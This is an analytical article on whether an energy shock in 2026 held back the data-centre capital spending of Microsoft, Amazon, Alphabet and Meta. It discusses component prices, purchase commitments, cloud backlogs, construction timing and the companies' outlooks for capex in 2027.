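Without the change in Microsoft's leases, the total would have risen by about $100 billion. Higher component prices account for at least $25 billion of that, and probably more, because the other three companies buy from many of the same suppliers. Higher prices made up 13% of Microsoft's April forecast. If they made up the same share of spending at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, they would account for another $74 billion of the increase, leaving almost nothing for extra capacity.

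That second calculation surely overstates the effect of memory prices. Amazon's total includes warehouses, robots and satellites, which need far less memory than an AI data centre. Memory prices had also already risen steeply when the companies made their first plans in January and February, so those plans must have allowed for some of the increase. Extra capacity therefore accounts for between almost nothing and $75 billion of the rise since the start of the year. Either way, the companies were still building far more than in 2025.

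Microsoft's capacity target suggests that prices mattered a good deal. In April, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had added a gigawatt of capacity in three months and was on track to double its total in two years. He said almost the same in July, with the target unchanged, even though the company's spending forecast had come in well above outside estimates.

Higher component prices cost far more than any plausible increase in American electricity bills would. Microsoft's $25 billion would pay for a year's electricity at about 60 of the one-gigawatt campuses in the earlier example, at $60 per MWh. The company accepted the extra cost and kept building. Hood said that newer customer contracts could reflect the higher prices, and that every competitor faced the same increase. Both points would apply to a general rise in American power prices, but less so to a rise in Europe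 alone, because customers could rent computing elsewhere.

### Why the 2026 plans were hard to change

By the end of June, the four companies had spent about $305 billion, nearly half of the original $635 billion plan. To cut the plan by 10%, or $63.5 billion, after their July results, they would have had to reduce the remaining $330 billion by 19% in five months.

The companies had also signed contracts for much of what they planned to buy. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's filing that the company has $924 billion of purchase commitments. Future leases and other obligations bring the total to $1.08 trillion, with payments stretching past 2031. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $108 billion a year, more than half of Alphabet's 2026 capex. Not all of it will count as capex, but Alphabet will owe the money regardless of the price of oil.

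Customers' orders had the same effect. Google Cloud had a backlog of $462 billion at the end of March, nearly twice as much as three months earlier, and Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years. That is roughly $116 billion a year, compared with Google Cloud's annual revenue of about $80 billion at the time. Google Cloud therefore had to grow by more than 40% just to deliver what it had already sold, though some of the orders were for chips that customers would install in their own buildings. By July the backlog had reached $514 billion, according to FN2's *Alphabet Inc. · GOOG · FY2026 Q2 · Calendar Q3 2026*.

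In July, Microsoft had $678 billion of commercial orders still to deliver, including office software as well as cloud computing. It expected to deliver about 30% of that amount within a year. Including Amazon's $496 billion, the three cloud companies had about $1.7 trillion of undelivered orders in mid-2026. A company that stopped building because energy was expensive would have risked failing to supply customers who had already signed contracts.

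In July, Hood told Moerdler that Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed, because the largest part of its spending went on processors with fairly short lead times. She said the company could also delay many of its building projects, or finish a building and install the chips later. Nadella added that people in the industry were reading about 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

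Her account probably holds better for a fall in demand than for a rise in costs. Leaving a hall empty saves Microsoft money if customers stop ordering, but loses it sales if electricity becomes more expensive while customers are still waiting. According to Chittum, Hood repeated in October that demand exceeded supply. The commitments made a sudden cut difficult, and Microsoft also had little reason to want one while customers were waiting.

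### Whether the effect will come later

An energy shock might take 12 to 18 months to affect company budgets, so the 2026 figures may be too early to test the warning. When the war began on 28 February, the companies had just set their budgets for the year and ordered much of the equipment. Long power contracts and utility tariffs that change slowly delay the higher bills, and customers take time to reduce their spending. On this view, any cuts would appear between about March and August 2027.

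Construction schedules strongly support the argument. Expensive energy mainly threatens sites where construction has not started, and cancelling one saves little money at first. Suppose a company abandoned the one-gigawatt campus from the earlier example in mid-2026, two years before its servers were due. If it had planned to spread the $13.7 billion construction cost evenly over those two years, it would save about $3.4 billion in 2026. Most of the remaining savings would come in 2028. To cut 2026 capex by $63.5 billion this way, the four companies would have had to abandon 18 or 19 such campuses.

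The delay is much shorter for other kinds of cut. Processors and other short-lived equipment made up about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in the first half of 2026 and three-quarters in the third quarter. Microsoft could have slowed these purchases within months if higher costs or weaker customers had changed its view of its existing sites. The price of new borrowing also rises immediately. A delay of 12 to 18 months is therefore plausible for new sites, but it cannot explain why spending on chips kept rising through October.

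Microsoft was the only one of the four to start a new budget year in 2026 with the oil shock under way, because its financial year began on 1 July, four months into the war. Hood forecast in July that capex would grow over that year, citing demand. But oil had fallen sharply by then, so her forecast is weaker evidence of how the shock affected its spending plans than one given in April or September would have been.

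The companies had no such comfort in October, when Brent averaged $124. Their comments on 2027 were as follows:

| Company | Outlook for 2027 capex |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | A significant increase, first forecast in April and repeated in October |
| Amazon | "Meaningfully more" than in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Faster growth from January to June, the second half of its financial year |
| Meta | No figure in April, but a hint of further growth |

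Meta's position is the vaguest. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in April that she expected computing to become even more central to the business (Bleeker, 2026, *Meta’s CFO Says “Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More*). In October the company said it expected to improve the cost efficiency of Muse, its AI, more than tenfold within a year. That could reduce the number of chips Meta needs, or attract so many users that Meta needs more.

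Some of the growth in 2027 will come from delays and higher prices. Deliveries that Microsoft missed in 2026 will add to its 2027 capex, and Hood cited higher memory and storage costs as one reason for the acceleration, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, 37% more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance and 14% more than the $878 billion consensus that Otto published in July.

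Amazon's forecast for 2028 is better evidence about new sites. In October it said AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double AWS's revenue in two years. To open buildings in 2028, Amazon has to start paying for many of them in 2026, while energy is expensive, so the forecast suggests it isn't quietly abandoning new sites because of fuel costs. But this is only a forecast, and Amazon gave it on a day when it had disappointing results to explain.

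Amazon, Alphabet and Meta usually publish their first full-year figures in late January or early February, shortly before the 12-month mark. The April and July 2027 results will fall within the period when the delayed effect should appear. A cut then would fit the argument only if the company blamed power, borrowing costs or customers weakened by expensive fuel, rather than the late chips Microsoft blamed in October 2026.
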